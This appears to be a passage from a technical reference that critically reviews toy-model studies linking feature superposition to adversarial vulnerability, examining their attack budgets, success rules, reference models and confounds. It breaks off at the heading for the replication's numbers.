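The 2022 attack always follows a row of WᵀW, so it stays inside the 20 directions that the model keeps. The model copies such a change perfectly, so the error measured against the attacked input does not change, as the critic concluded. But an unrestricted attacker can also move the input along the directions that the model ignores. The target then changes while the output does not, and the error rises by half. The reference model can therefore be attacked successfully, for a reason unrelated to overlapping features.

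If the target is the attacked input, gradient attacks would find this at once, because the gradient at the clean input points straight into the ignored directions. With the original input as the target, the gradient at the clean input is exactly zero. The model's existing error lies entirely in directions that its output cannot reach, so no small change increases the error to first order, and an attacker has to start from a slightly displaced point. Gorton and Lewis add a little noise before taking their gradient step to get around problems with the ReLU, and that noise would also solve the zero-gradient problem.

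### A reference model that could fail

The critic was right about the exact copier but probably wrong about the published ratio, because its reference model had some error to divide by. The underlying worry still holds, because the reference model's score still follows from algebra: it is zero, λ², or a clean error plus a known amount. A useful reference model is one whose score under attack can't be calculated before training.

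A model with 100 hidden dimensions for 100 features does not have to mix them. It can also be trained on the same sparse data as the model with superposition and given the same budget, which removes two differences between the models. But widening the hidden layer is not enough by itself, because the wider model is again the exact copier. It can be used to calibrate the measurement, by confirming that the code returns 0 or λ² where it should, but not to test the hypothesis.

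A harder task would help more. Olah and colleagues replace copying with

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a fixed random matrix and v a vector whose entries are all −0.1. The network has separate weights for compressing the input and for producing the output. In their main example it squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions. They built it to study interference weights and did not attack it, but it has a property that the copying task lacks. The right answer for an attacked input is ReLU(A(x + δ) + v), which is neither the original input nor the attacked one. An experimenter can compute it exactly and charge the model only for departing from it, so a change that the task itself calls for costs nothing.

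The reference model would be the same network with 128 hidden dimensions. With unlimited data and perfect training, it would learn A exactly and become unbreakable again, so the experimenter should train it on a limited number of examples. Its weights would then contain estimation errors, which an attacker could add up across many inputs, as with interference. Replacing the copying task with classification would not be enough, because a toy classifier can also have a reference model that is robust by definition.

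The superposition account could fail under this set-up. If the wide model, trained on few examples, were as easy to attack as the compressed model at the same clean error, overlap would be only one of several sources of small wrong weights, and no more dangerous than the others. If the compressed model were still several times as vulnerable, the difference would be hard to attribute to the choice of target or to a denominator near zero.

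## Changing sparsity and adversarial training: two toy-model studies

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues attacked toy models as a side experiment and found a correlation between superposition and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis made these attacks their main subject in August 2025 and looked for evidence that the link is causal. They changed superposition and measured vulnerability, then trained for robustness and measured superposition. Elimadi (2026) proposed an explanation for the second result in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* Both studies use the same copying network, with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

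### Thirty models at thirty densities

Gorton and Lewis trained thirty models in parallel, each on data of a different density. The densities fall in equal ratios from 1.0, where every feature is present in every input, to 0.1, so each model's inputs have about 8% fewer active features than the previous model's. They report each model's vulnerability as a multiple of the densest model's.

Their main attack is a single gradient step after a little added noise, with a budget of 10% of the average input norm.

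As the data became sparser, vulnerability and features per dimension both rose, though features per dimension plateaued where the features sat in antipodal pairs. In an appendix, Gorton and Lewis repeated the sweep with the 2022-style attack and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two measures. That attack takes its directions from the weights, and a close match follows from the algebra of row lengths, so the correlation mostly confirms that the 2022 result replicates.

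The gradient attack is a more independent test because it follows the loss. Its curve is less regular, with vulnerability dropping sharply where the features pair up in opposite directions and then climbing again. Gorton and Lewis call the dip striking and list it among their unexplained findings.

### Each model faces a different task

Experimenters can't set the amount of superposition in these models directly, so Gorton and Lewis change the data, which changes how much superposition the models learn. They then attack each model on its own kind of data, so two points on the curve differ in weights, inputs and attack size.

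Elhage and colleagues had warned about this in a note to a different experiment, in which networks computed absolute values. They wrote that losses at different sparsities are "not comparable", because each loss belongs to a different task, so comparing them doesn't measure the benefit of superposition. The same warning applies to losses under attack.

The inputs change a lot. An active feature has a random value between 0 and 1, and the square of that value averages ⅓. An input with 100 features at density p therefore has an expected squared length of 100p/3, and its average length is close to the square root of that.

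| Density | Active features | Average input length | 10% budget | Budget squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The budget shrinks about threefold over the sweep. When a model starts with no error, its squared error grows roughly with the square of the budget, so the same weights would have about a tenth as much squared error at the sparse end.

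Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the changing data make the comparison subtle, but argue that the bias should make sparse models look more robust than they are. With fewer active features, fewer ReLUs are active, so less of an attack passes through. If vulnerability still rises with sparsity, the true effect must be larger than the measured one.

The part about the ReLUs is correct for features in antipodal pairs. When both features of a pair are absent, an attack does half as much squared damage as when both ReLUs are open. The shrinking budget, which Gorton and Lewis do not mention, has a larger effect in the same direction.

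This assumes that each model's budget depends on its own data. Gorton and Lewis describe the test budget only as 10% of the average input norm, without saying which inputs they averaged over. They trained the thirty models simultaneously, so they may have taken one average over all thirty data sets. In that case, every model's test budget was about 0.34, which is 6% of the input norm for the densest model and 19% for the sparsest, and the bias would favor their finding. Their training budget is 10% of each input's own norm, which makes a shared average less likely.

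The score is also uncertain, but Gorton and Lewis must have used the increase in error under attack, the error under attack relative to each model's own clean error, or something similar. Plain error under attack would have made the sparsest model look more robust than the dense reference, and they found the opposite. At density 0.1, a model that ignores its input and outputs each feature's average has a squared error of 3.1, and a trained model should do better. Even with three features per dimension, evenly spread, a 10% attack could raise the total to at most about 5.3. The dense reference has an error of about 6.7 without an attack.

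### A possible explanation for the dip

The plateau is an unplanned control because superposition stays nearly constant there while the data keep getting sparser. Any change in vulnerability along the plateau therefore comes mostly from the data.

Its starting point follows from a short calculation. An antipodal pair errs only when both features are active, which gives it an expected squared error of p²/3 on these data. A model that gives the dimension to one feature and outputs the average of the other has an error of p/3 − p²/4. The pair has the lower error when

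p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7

This is a density of 0.57, or 1/p = 1.75. Gorton and Lewis report that superposition begins at 1/p of about 1.7, and that a second transition, to arrangements denser than pairs, occurs at about 4 (density 0.25).

Now suppose the weights don't change at all between those two densities. The model has twenty exact pairs with zero bias, and it outputs the average for each of the other sixty features. The target is the original input. If an attacker shifts the hidden value of a pair by s, the error rises by s². If both features of the pair are active, the attacker also gains up to 2bs, where b is the smaller of the two values, because the attack then enlarges an error that the model was already making. (This holds until the shift reaches the difference between the two values.)

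| | Pairs, density 0.57 | Pairs, density 0.25 | Reference, density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both features active | 6.5 of 20 | 1.25 of 20 | none exist |
| Clean squared error | 8.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Added by the strongest 10% attack | about 1.3 | about 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Added, as a share of clean error | 15% | 7% | 5% |

Measured by the increase in error, this model is about four times as vulnerable as the reference at the start of the plateau and no more vulnerable at the end. If the increase is instead measured as a share of clean error, the ratio falls from about 3 to 1.4. Superposition stays at exactly two features per dimension throughout the plateau.

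These figures support Gorton and Lewis's reply, since sparser data make the same weights look more robust. The figures also suggest that Gorton and Lewis's dip may come from the data and have little to do with any special robustness of antipodal pairs. Beyond the plateau, features pack more tightly, positive interference appears, and vulnerability could rise again.

The explanation is tentative, partly because a single gradient step does much less damage than the strongest attack. At density 0.57, it would increase the error by only about 0.3, out of a possible 1.3. The step pushes many pairs past the point where the damage peaks, and for some it reduces the error. An attack with many small steps would avoid this overshoot. If the single step is much less effective at some densities than at others, part of the published curve reflects the attack rather than the models.

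A direct check would be to attack all the models on the plateau with the same inputs and budget. If the dip disappeared, that would mean the data caused it. This check would not work over the whole sweep, because a model trained on fully dense data does very badly on sparse data. At density 0.1, the reference model would have a clean error of about 19, six times that of a model that ignores its input.

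### Standard and robust models at the same sparsity

Gorton and Lewis also compared models while keeping the data fixed. At each density, they trained a second model on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The two models at a given density therefore have the same task and can be tested with the same attack, which removes the problem with the sweep.

The adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis drew each model as a network of features, with thicker lines for larger overlaps. They found that the robust models had very similar geometry to the standard ones despite less superposition. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the standard model. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the standard model, while in the robust model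 they activated about as few as clean inputs did.

A modest drop in the number of features can halve the overlap, so halving it doesn't require a large reorganization. If a model that spreads 60 features evenly over 20 dimensions drops to 46 features, its total squared overlap halves, while the number of features per dimension falls only from 3.0 to 2.3.

This is much better evidence that training for robustness reduces superposition than the sweep was. Gorton and Lewis believe they were the first to show causation in this direction. But Elhage and colleagues had already seen superposition fall in a brief trial of adversarial training, so the newer contribution is a systematic comparison. It uses a budget of 10%, whereas the earlier trial needed 80% to remove superposition completely.

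The adversarial training study is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. Adversarial training rewards robustness directly and can change the biases and the lengths of the weights as well as the number of features. Any of these changes might improve robustness. Gorton and Lewis present the robust models as a cross-check on the sparsity sweep because superposition changes while the data stays the same, but the training method also changes.

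An experimenter could separate the two by reducing superposition without using attacks in training. Elhage and colleagues mention that penalizing the total size of the hidden activations is an easy way to remove superposition from toy models, though this raises the loss. The experimenter could train several models at one density with different penalties and then attack them. If vulnerability fell along with superposition, the causal claim would be considerably stronger, but the experimenter would have to check that the penalty had not simply shrunk all the weights.

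The robust and standard models may also differ in training time. Gorton and Lewis trained the robust models for 150,000 steps, citing a practice of training such models for longer than standard ones, but they don't say how many steps they used for the standard models. In a later comment, two members of Elhage's team note that longer training seems to produce cleaner geometric structure, so both kinds of model should be trained for the same length of time.

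### More robust than their superposition predicts

Gorton and Lewis were surprised that the robust models were often less vulnerable than standard models with the same number of features per dimension. They conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others, and that a single number for superposition does not capture this difference.

That may be right, but matching models by superposition again means comparing models trained on different data. Adversarial training lowers features per dimension at every density, so a robust model with, say, 2.3 features per dimension must have trained on sparser data than a standard model with the same ratio. An attacker then has a smaller budget and fewer active features to exploit. As the calculation for antipodal pairs showed, this alone can make identical weights look several times more robust. The surprise may therefore be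 partly or entirely an effect of the data.

Another possibility is that adversarial training could make a network more robust while keeping most of its features. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves, for a different kind of network, that adversarial training removes small dense mixtures of features from the weights and changes the weights only locally. Such a change would fit the similar geometry that Gorton and Lewis saw, and it would hardly affect features per dimension, because small unwanted weights add very little to a sum of squares.

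By default, Gorton and Lewis trained and tested the robust models with the same one-step attack, so their results may not show whether the models resist stronger attacks. Image classifiers trained against a one-step attack sometimes learn to resist only that attack and remain easy to fool with a stronger one such as PGD. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weaker attack. Adding noise before the step, as Gorton and Lewis do, helps prevent it, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even a leading noise-based method fails at larger perturbation budgets.

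Nobody has shown that this happened in the toy models. Testing for it with PGD would take little computation, because the network has only 2,100 parameters. The claim of extra robustness depends on the result, but the fall in superposition does not, because Gorton and Lewis measured it from the weights. They also report signs of reduced superposition in robust versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier.

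### Does adversarial training drop the fragile features?

To explain why adversarial training reduces superposition, Elimadi borrows the idea of non-robust features, which are fragile patterns in the data, from the rival theory of adversarial examples. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model abandon these features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition.

The experiments follow the protocol of Gorton and Lewis, with an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, a one-step attack applied after adding noise, and 150,000 training steps. Elimadi scores the output against the clean input. The paper covers sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. At 0.7 and below, models dropped most features however Elimadi trained them, and at 0.98 and above, both kinds of model kept all 100 features.

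The four remaining sparsity values are ones where adversarial training reliably made the model lose extra features. Elimadi chose the range by looking at the outcome, so the finding that adversarial training drops more features at all four partly reflects that choice. The excluded results are also useful, because adversarial training apparently did not make the model drop anything at a sparsity of 0.98, and the proposed explanation should cover that case too. Elimadi also gives no reason for leaving out the values between 0.80 and 0.88.

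In the first experiment, all the features have the same distribution, so none is more fragile than any other. This is a problem for the account, because the model can't be dropping a fragile class. Which features it loses presumably depends on the random starting weights. A simpler explanation is enough here. Each additional feature adds overlap, and attacks make overlap more harmful, so the model keeps fewer features.

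Elimadi argues that the dropped features had the most harmful overlaps, measured after rescaling the feature directions to a common length. But a feature counts as dropped only if its direction is shorter than 0.01, so the rescaling enlarges it at least a hundredfold. Before rescaling, a dropped feature's overlap with a feature of length 1 is below 0.01, too small to disturb much. Its direction at the end of training is also weak evidence of the overlaps it had when the model was losing it.

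The kept features' overlaps with all other features add up to about −1, which shows that the features are balanced. Elimadi takes this sum as a sign of antipodal pairs, but any group of length-1 directions that cancel one another out gives the same result. A triangle gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and a pentagon gives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −1.

### Thirty strong features and seventy weak ones

For the second experiment, Elimadi built data in which the robust and non-robust features are known in advance, multiplying the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities. The standard model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

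The sizes of the features and the attack make such a clean result hard to avoid. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. The table uses Elimadi's published data-generation code.

| | Sparsity 0.78 | Sparsity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an active strong feature | 4.7 to 6.0 | 5.4 to 6.0 |
| Value of an active weak feature | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
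| Attack budget | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Budget divided by the average active weak feature | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Combined length of all active weak features | 0.70 | 0.50 |

At a sparsity of 0.90, the attack budget is about five times the size of an active weak feature and about a sixth of the size of a strong one. An attacker could erase every weak feature in a typical input and still have most of the squared budget left, but could not erase even one strong feature.

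Ignoring the weak features also adds little error, because together they account for about 0.3% of the average squared length of an input. At a sparsity of 0.90, a model that ignores all 70 and outputs their averages incurs a squared error of only 0.23 per input. If it used a separate dimension for just one of them, an attacker could add 0.88 to the error of that single output. Because half of the training inputs are attacked, training strongly favors dropping the weak features.

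The threshold may partly explain why the standard model appears to keep the weak features. A feature counts as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01. The model restores a feature in proportion to the squared length, so a feature with a length of 0.02 counts even though the model returns only 0.04% of its value. A plot of all 100 lengths would show whether the standard model stored the weak features or kept only small remnants of them.

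Elimadi's code also departs from the usual toy data. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each feature and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity S, so active values lie between S and 1. In the data of Elhage and colleagues, active values range from 0 to 1 at every sparsity. Raising S from 0.78 to 0.90 in Elimadi's code makes features active less often, but it also raises their average active value from 0.89 to 0.95 and more than halves the range of those values, so that an active feature is almost an on-off signal at 0.90.

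This matters for any claim that an effect does or doesn't depend on sparsity, because two properties change together. It also complicates the comparison with Gorton and Lewis, assuming they used the standard data. At a sparsity of 0.90, Elimadi's unscaled inputs have an average length of about 3.0, against 1.8 for the standard data, and the attack budget grows in the same proportion. Drawing the value and the on-off choice separately would fix this with one line of code.

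### An older result with the same threshold

Theorists had already shown that adversarial training discards features that are small compared with the attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a binary classifier. One strong feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Many weak features each have only a small average value, η, in the direction of the correct label, but a classifier that pools them can be more than 99% accurate.

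Their attacker may change every feature by up to ε. If ε is at least 2η, the attacker can shift all the weak features so that together they support the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training gives the weak features a weight of zero in this case. They described the attack budget as an implicit threshold for how strongly a feature must correlate with the label before a robust classifier can use it. As expected, a linear classifier they trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens put no weight on pixels below a certain correlation with the label.

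Elimadi's result has much the same logic, but for copying rather than classification. The earlier attacker can change every feature by the full ε, while Elimadi's has to split one L2 budget among them. This difference hardly matters when the budget is larger than all the active weak features combined.

Elimadi based the data most directly on a more recent theory, from Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024). They analyse a two-layer image classifier whose inputs consist of many patches. They assume that robust features are much stronger than non-robust ones but appear in fewer patches, and they set the attack budget at the scale of the non-robust features. Under these assumptions, they prove that standard training mostly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

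The weak features in their data are worth learning because, summed over all patches, they outweigh the robust features even by a measure that favors strong signals. Elimadi interprets "denser" as more numerous, with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones, but each weak feature is active no more often than a strong one, and the weak features together carry a negligible share of the signal. Elimadi's data therefore lacks the incentive that makes standard classifiers fragile. The copying task also has no label for a feature to predict, so Elimadi acknowledges that the planted classes are only an approximation.

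Varying the budget while keeping the features fixed would have given the experiment a chance to fail. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker could no longer erase even one active weak feature. If adversarial training still dropped all 70 weak features, something other than their size relative to the attack would have to explain it. Another test could use features with a smooth range of sizes, from 0.2 to 6.0, to see whether the cutoff moves with the budget, as the older theory suggests it should. A control trained on random noise of the same length as the attack would show whether the perturbation has to be adversarial for features to be dropped.

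### When robustness does not reduce superposition

Both toy studies found that adversarial training lowers superposition, but it does not always do so in trained classifiers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features image classifiers effectively use. Adversarial training raised that number by up to 100% on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Because the estimates depend on the autoencoder, Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading the numbers as literal counts.

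The toy model used by Gorton and Lewis and by Elimadi resembles the narrow networks because it has dimensions for only a fifth of its features. A wide classifier under attack can learn additional features that help it identify the right class, but the toy model only copies its input, so it can never represent more than the 100 features it receives. The two toy studies could therefore hardly have found the increase that Bereska and colleagues saw.

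## A toy classifier trained with cross-entropy, and its replication

When an attacker changes a copying model's input, the correct output becomes ambiguous, so the experimenter has to choose a target, and the score depends on that choice. A classifier avoids this problem if the experimenter can compute the correct class of every input, including attacked ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., first posted in October 2025 under another title and revised in June 2026) uses such a task. The paper provides the main toy-model evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

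Research fellows reran the toy experiments in 2026 and reproduced all three main findings, but many of their numbers were quite different. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

### Which group has the largest sum?

The input consists of k groups of p numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. With three groups of two, the input (0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.4) has sums of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so it belongs to the second class. In the basic version, the numbers are independent and sparse, as in the copying model.

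The network squeezes the input into m dimensions and then computes one score per class:

h = Ex

z = Dh

E is the encoder and D is the decoder. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Row c of D is the class vector of class c, the direction in the hidden layer that most increases that class's score. When m is smaller than k, the class vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. The main model has no ReLU and no biases, but Stevinson and colleagues also tested a variant with both.

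The network converts its scores into probabilities and is trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Squared error would require the network to reconstruct its input values, but here the correct class only needs the highest score, which is possible even with seven classes in two dimensions. If the seven class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle and only class 3 is active, the hidden layer's output lies along vector 3 and score 3 is the highest. The trained models were more than 95% accurate.

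### When an attack counts

Researchers have used several definitions of a successful attack, often without stating which one. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sets out three of them formally. Below, f is the model's prediction, c is the true class, x is the original input and x′ is the attacked input.

| Rule | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) |
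| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier | f(x′) ≠ f(x) and c(x′) = c(x) |

The error-region rule is arguably the most natural, because it counts an attack only if the model ends up wrong. But it needs a label for the attacked input, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that such labels usually don't exist. Nobody has labelled every slightly altered photograph, for example, but in the toy task the experimenter can get the label by adding up the groups again.

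The rule for the toy classifier closely resembles one that Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) use in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They judge a model against a base classifier, such as human vision, and ignore any change to the input that alters the base classifier's answer. They also require the model's answer to have been correct before the attack. Stevinson and colleagues don't state that condition, so an attack that corrects a mistake would count as a success. This should matter little, because accuracy is above 95%.

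Unlike the error-region rule, their rule also leaves out failures in which the attacker changes the true class but the model's prediction stays the same.

### Deriving the best attack

Suppose the attacker wants to move an input from its current class s to a target class t. The model switches when the score for t overtakes the score for s. Write dₛ and dₜ for the two class vectors. An attack δ changes the difference between the scores by

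(dₜ − dₛ)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(dₜ − dₛ)

For a fixed length ε, this dot product is largest when δ points along the second vector. The best attack is therefore

δ = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = Eᵀ(dₜ − dₛ)

and it moves the score difference by ε‖g‖. In the first version of the paper, Stevinson and colleagues assumed that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. The revised proof lets the two matrices differ. They also added a warning that a third class may lie between s and t, in which case the formula may not give the best route to t.

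Each entry of g is the overlap between one input's direction and the difference of the two class vectors. An attacker who follows the formula thus changes many inputs that have nothing to do with either class. Four classes in two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose each class has one input, classes 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, and classes 3 and 4 point in opposite directions at right angles to them. The scores are then

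z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, z₃ = x₃ − x₄, z₄ = x₄ − x₃

For example, the model correctly predicts class 1 for the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), with a score of 0.4 against 0.1 for class 3. To reach class 3 with a budget of 0.2, the formula gives δ = (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and the attacked input is (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0). Class 3 now scores 0.3 and class 1 scores 0.2, so the prediction changes. The first coordinate is still the largest, so the true class is still 1 and the attack counts.

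When the model has four dimensions, one per class, the best attack changes only inputs 1 and 3, giving about (0.36, 0.1, 0.34, 0.1), and the prediction stays at class 1. This attack moves the true values closer together than the attack on the two-dimensional model did. In the two-dimensional model, half of the change in the scores came from inputs 2 and 4, which don't affect whether class 1 or class 3 is correct.

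The same arrangement also has the other kind of failure. Raising inputs 3 and 4 by 0.35 each leaves the hidden layer unchanged because the two changes cancel. The true class becomes class 3, with a value of 0.55, but the model still predicts class 1. The success rule does not count this attack, so it understates how much superposition harms the model.

In the first version, Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This result is a good check on the code, but it already follows from the formula, because that class vector has zero overlap with the others.

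### Is a cosine of 0.97 surprising?

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on trained models, with an L2 budget of 0.2 and five random seeds. They compared the successful attacks with the formula using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They used random directions as a baseline. The replicators repeated the test and added a second baseline of only those random directions that succeeded as attacks.

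| Classes | Dimensions | PGD, paper | PGD, replication | Random directions | Random directions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.639 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.432 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.213 |

The random-direction column holds the replication's figures. The paper's are also about zero.

Plain random directions are a very weak baseline. They average zero because each direction is as likely as its opposite, whatever the model has learned. A successful attack can't average zero. To flip a prediction, it must move the score difference by at least the current gap, and the most that any attack can achieve is ε‖g‖. A full-length change that flips the prediction therefore has a cosine of at least

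(current score gap) / (ε‖g‖)

In the four-class example, the gap is 0.3 and an attacker can gain at most 0.4. Every full-length change that turns class 1 into class 3 therefore has a cosine of at least 0.75 with the formula's direction, whether the change was found with a gradient or picked at random.

The filtered baseline accounts for this. For six classes in two dimensions, 0.64 of the apparent match comes from considering only successful attacks. That leaves an excess of 0.36 attributable to PGD, compared with nearly 1 under the plain baseline. In the largest model, the excess is still about 0.79 because, even after filtering, random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

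But the cosine should be high here even without superposition. In a linear network, the gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the formula's directions toward each rival class, with weights equal to the model's probabilities for those rivals. Once one rival is much more probable than the others, PGD follows the formula almost exactly. The paper's cosines are probably lower because Stevinson and colleagues stopped PGD at the first changed prediction, whereas the replicators let it keep improving. The replicators also favor this explanation.

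The replicators also ran targeted attacks on every ordered pair of classes and found cosines above 0.96 for both successful and failed attacks. This was true even with as many dimensions as classes, where the attacks followed the formula but still failed. The match therefore confirms the formula and shows that PGD works in these models, but it can't be used to distinguish a model with superposition from one without.

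Within a model, the same targeted attacks succeeded more often between classes whose vectors interfered more. This result is more useful because the comparisons share a network, a training set and a budget, so none of these can explain the difference.

### A reference model that is robust by definition

For a model without superposition, Stevinson and colleagues set m equal to k, so each class can have its own dimension. In the first version, they report no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. They explain that an attacker can change this model's prediction only by making another group's sum the largest, which also changes the true class, so the attack doesn't count as a success.

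Under the definition from Suggala and colleagues, a model that agrees with the base classifier everywhere also has zero adversarial risk, because any change that preserves the base classifier's answer preserves the model's answer. They regard this as a virtue, and in general it is. Under the usual definitions, two nearby points with different correct labels make every accurate classifier look fragile, and they argue that this created the illusion of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But in a comparison between models, the reference could not have scored anything else, much like the exact copier.

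Training was the only thing that could have gone wrong, because the reference is perfectly robust only if it has learned the rule exactly. The 1,000 failed attacks show that it came close, but it wasn't always exact. The revised version gives a robust accuracy of 98.7% for two classes in two dimensions and 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions.

Tiny errors can matter a lot under this rule, depending on the attack. Suppose a model with two classes and two dimensions gives the second coordinate 1% too much weight, and an attacker starts from the input (0.2, 0), lowering the first coordinate and raising the second by equal amounts. The model's prediction changes when each has moved by 0.0995, and the true class changes at 0.1. The attack counts only between these two points, which are about 0.0007 apart measured along the attack. PGD with the paper's settings takes steps of a quarter of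 the budget, or 0.05 at a budget of 0.2, so it will nearly always jump over this window and record a failure.

A complete search would find it. At a budget of 0.2, the search would succeed on 28% of the inputs in the first class (those below 0.28, if only one input is active and its value is random) and on none in the second, where the model's error is in the opposite direction. Robust accuracy would therefore be about 86%. Shrinking the error in the weights from 1% to 0.01% would narrow the window but leave the 86% unchanged, since the rule counts successes regardless of how wrong the model was.

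An experimenter could fix this by recording how much of the true gap remains when the prediction flips, which is half in the four-class example with two dimensions and 0.5% in the slightly imperfect reference. This measure would clearly separate the two models even under a perfect attack, and the reference's good score would no longer depend on the coarseness of PGD.

### Two dimensions and a growing number of classes

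Comparing m = k with a smaller m also changes the model's capacity. A narrow network might be fragile simply because it is narrow. Stevinson and colleagues dealt with this by fixing m at 2 and changing the number of classes, which is the best control in the first version. These are the robust accuracies for uncorrelated inputs, in percent:

| Classes | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
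| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 87.0 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 8 | 77.7 | 56.3 | 24.9 |

The two-class row is again the reference, and its 100% must come from recomputed labels. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can often change a two-class input so that it truly belongs to the other class, and scoring against the original label would have counted the model's correct answer as an error.

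Robust accuracy falls at every budget as classes are added. Clean accuracy stays at 99.5% or above throughout, so the models aren't simply getting worse at the task. Differences in width can't explain the fall because every model has two dimensions.

The first comparison fixes the width but changes the number of classes, and with it the number of rivals that an attacker can choose from. The later results for m = 5 allow a comparison that changes the width and nearly fixes the number of classes. In the revised paper, the model with five classes in five dimensions has a robust accuracy of 92.0%, while the model with six classes in two dimensions has 31.0%. The replication's figures for the same models are 97.3% and 50.4%. One extra class is unlikely to account for a drop of that size. Vulnerability rose with crowding in both comparisons.

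Correlation between inputs also appears to affect robustness, separately from crowding. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional test on strongly correlated inputs, where certain classes tend to be active together. With six classes and an attack budget of 0.1, robust accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 75.4% for uncorrelated inputs, although the ratio of classes to dimensions was three in both cases. Clean accuracy was also slightly lower for the correlated inputs, at 97.7%. Correlated data probably contain more inputs on which two classes are nearly tied, so an attacker would need a smaller perturbation to change the prediction.

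*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* states in its plain-language summary that in simple models "this overlap alone creates these vulnerabilities". That seems right for the linear toy classifier, and the algebra would support it even without the experiments. Overlap isn't the only possible cause, since the paper's first version also reports that a small model without superposition was vulnerable to attack.

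### A larger budget that did less damage

With four classes and uncorrelated inputs, robust accuracy was 88.1% at a budget of 0.1 and 99.4% at 0.5. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so robust accuracy should not rise. This rise fails one of the basic checks from Carlini and colleagues and means the attack at 0.5 missed many adversarial examples. In the four-class models trained on correlated inputs, robust accuracy rose much less, from 88.7% to 90.0%.

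The success rule suggests one explanation. PGD raises the loss without checking the true class, so a strong attack may turn an input into a real member of another class, which doesn't count as a success. Suppose that one coordinate of the input is active with a random value a, and that the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε allowed, except that none can go below zero. In the four-class arrangement from the worked example, the attacked input is (a − ε, ε, ε, 0). The prediction changes if a is below 3ε, and the true class stays the same if a is above 2ε, so the attack succeeds only when a is between 2ε and 3ε.

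| Budget | Values of a that count | Predicted robust accuracy | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 95% | 94.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 90% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | none | 100% | 99.4% |

The agreement is suspiciously good for such a crude model, and it does not extend to the other rows. By the same reasoning, no attack at 0.5 should have counted with six or eight classes either, but the reported robust accuracies there are 62.9% and 24.9%. Overshooting may therefore be part of the explanation, but something else must differ between the rows.

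One possible explanation for the 11-point rise is a difference in samples. The eight-class models have clean accuracies of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.5% at the three attack budgets, but clean accuracy is measured without an attack, so it can't depend on the budget. Each column probably comes from different trained models or different test inputs. That alone seems unlikely to produce the rise, but it means the columns are not strictly comparable.

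The experimenter can easily fix this by attacking the same models and inputs at every budget, testing every step of the attack against both conditions, and carrying any success found at a smaller budget over to the larger ones. With the same models and inputs, robust accuracy for four classes at 0.5 could then be no higher than 88.1%. Similarly, when several attacks are available, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example by the attack that did best on it.

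### The replication's numbers

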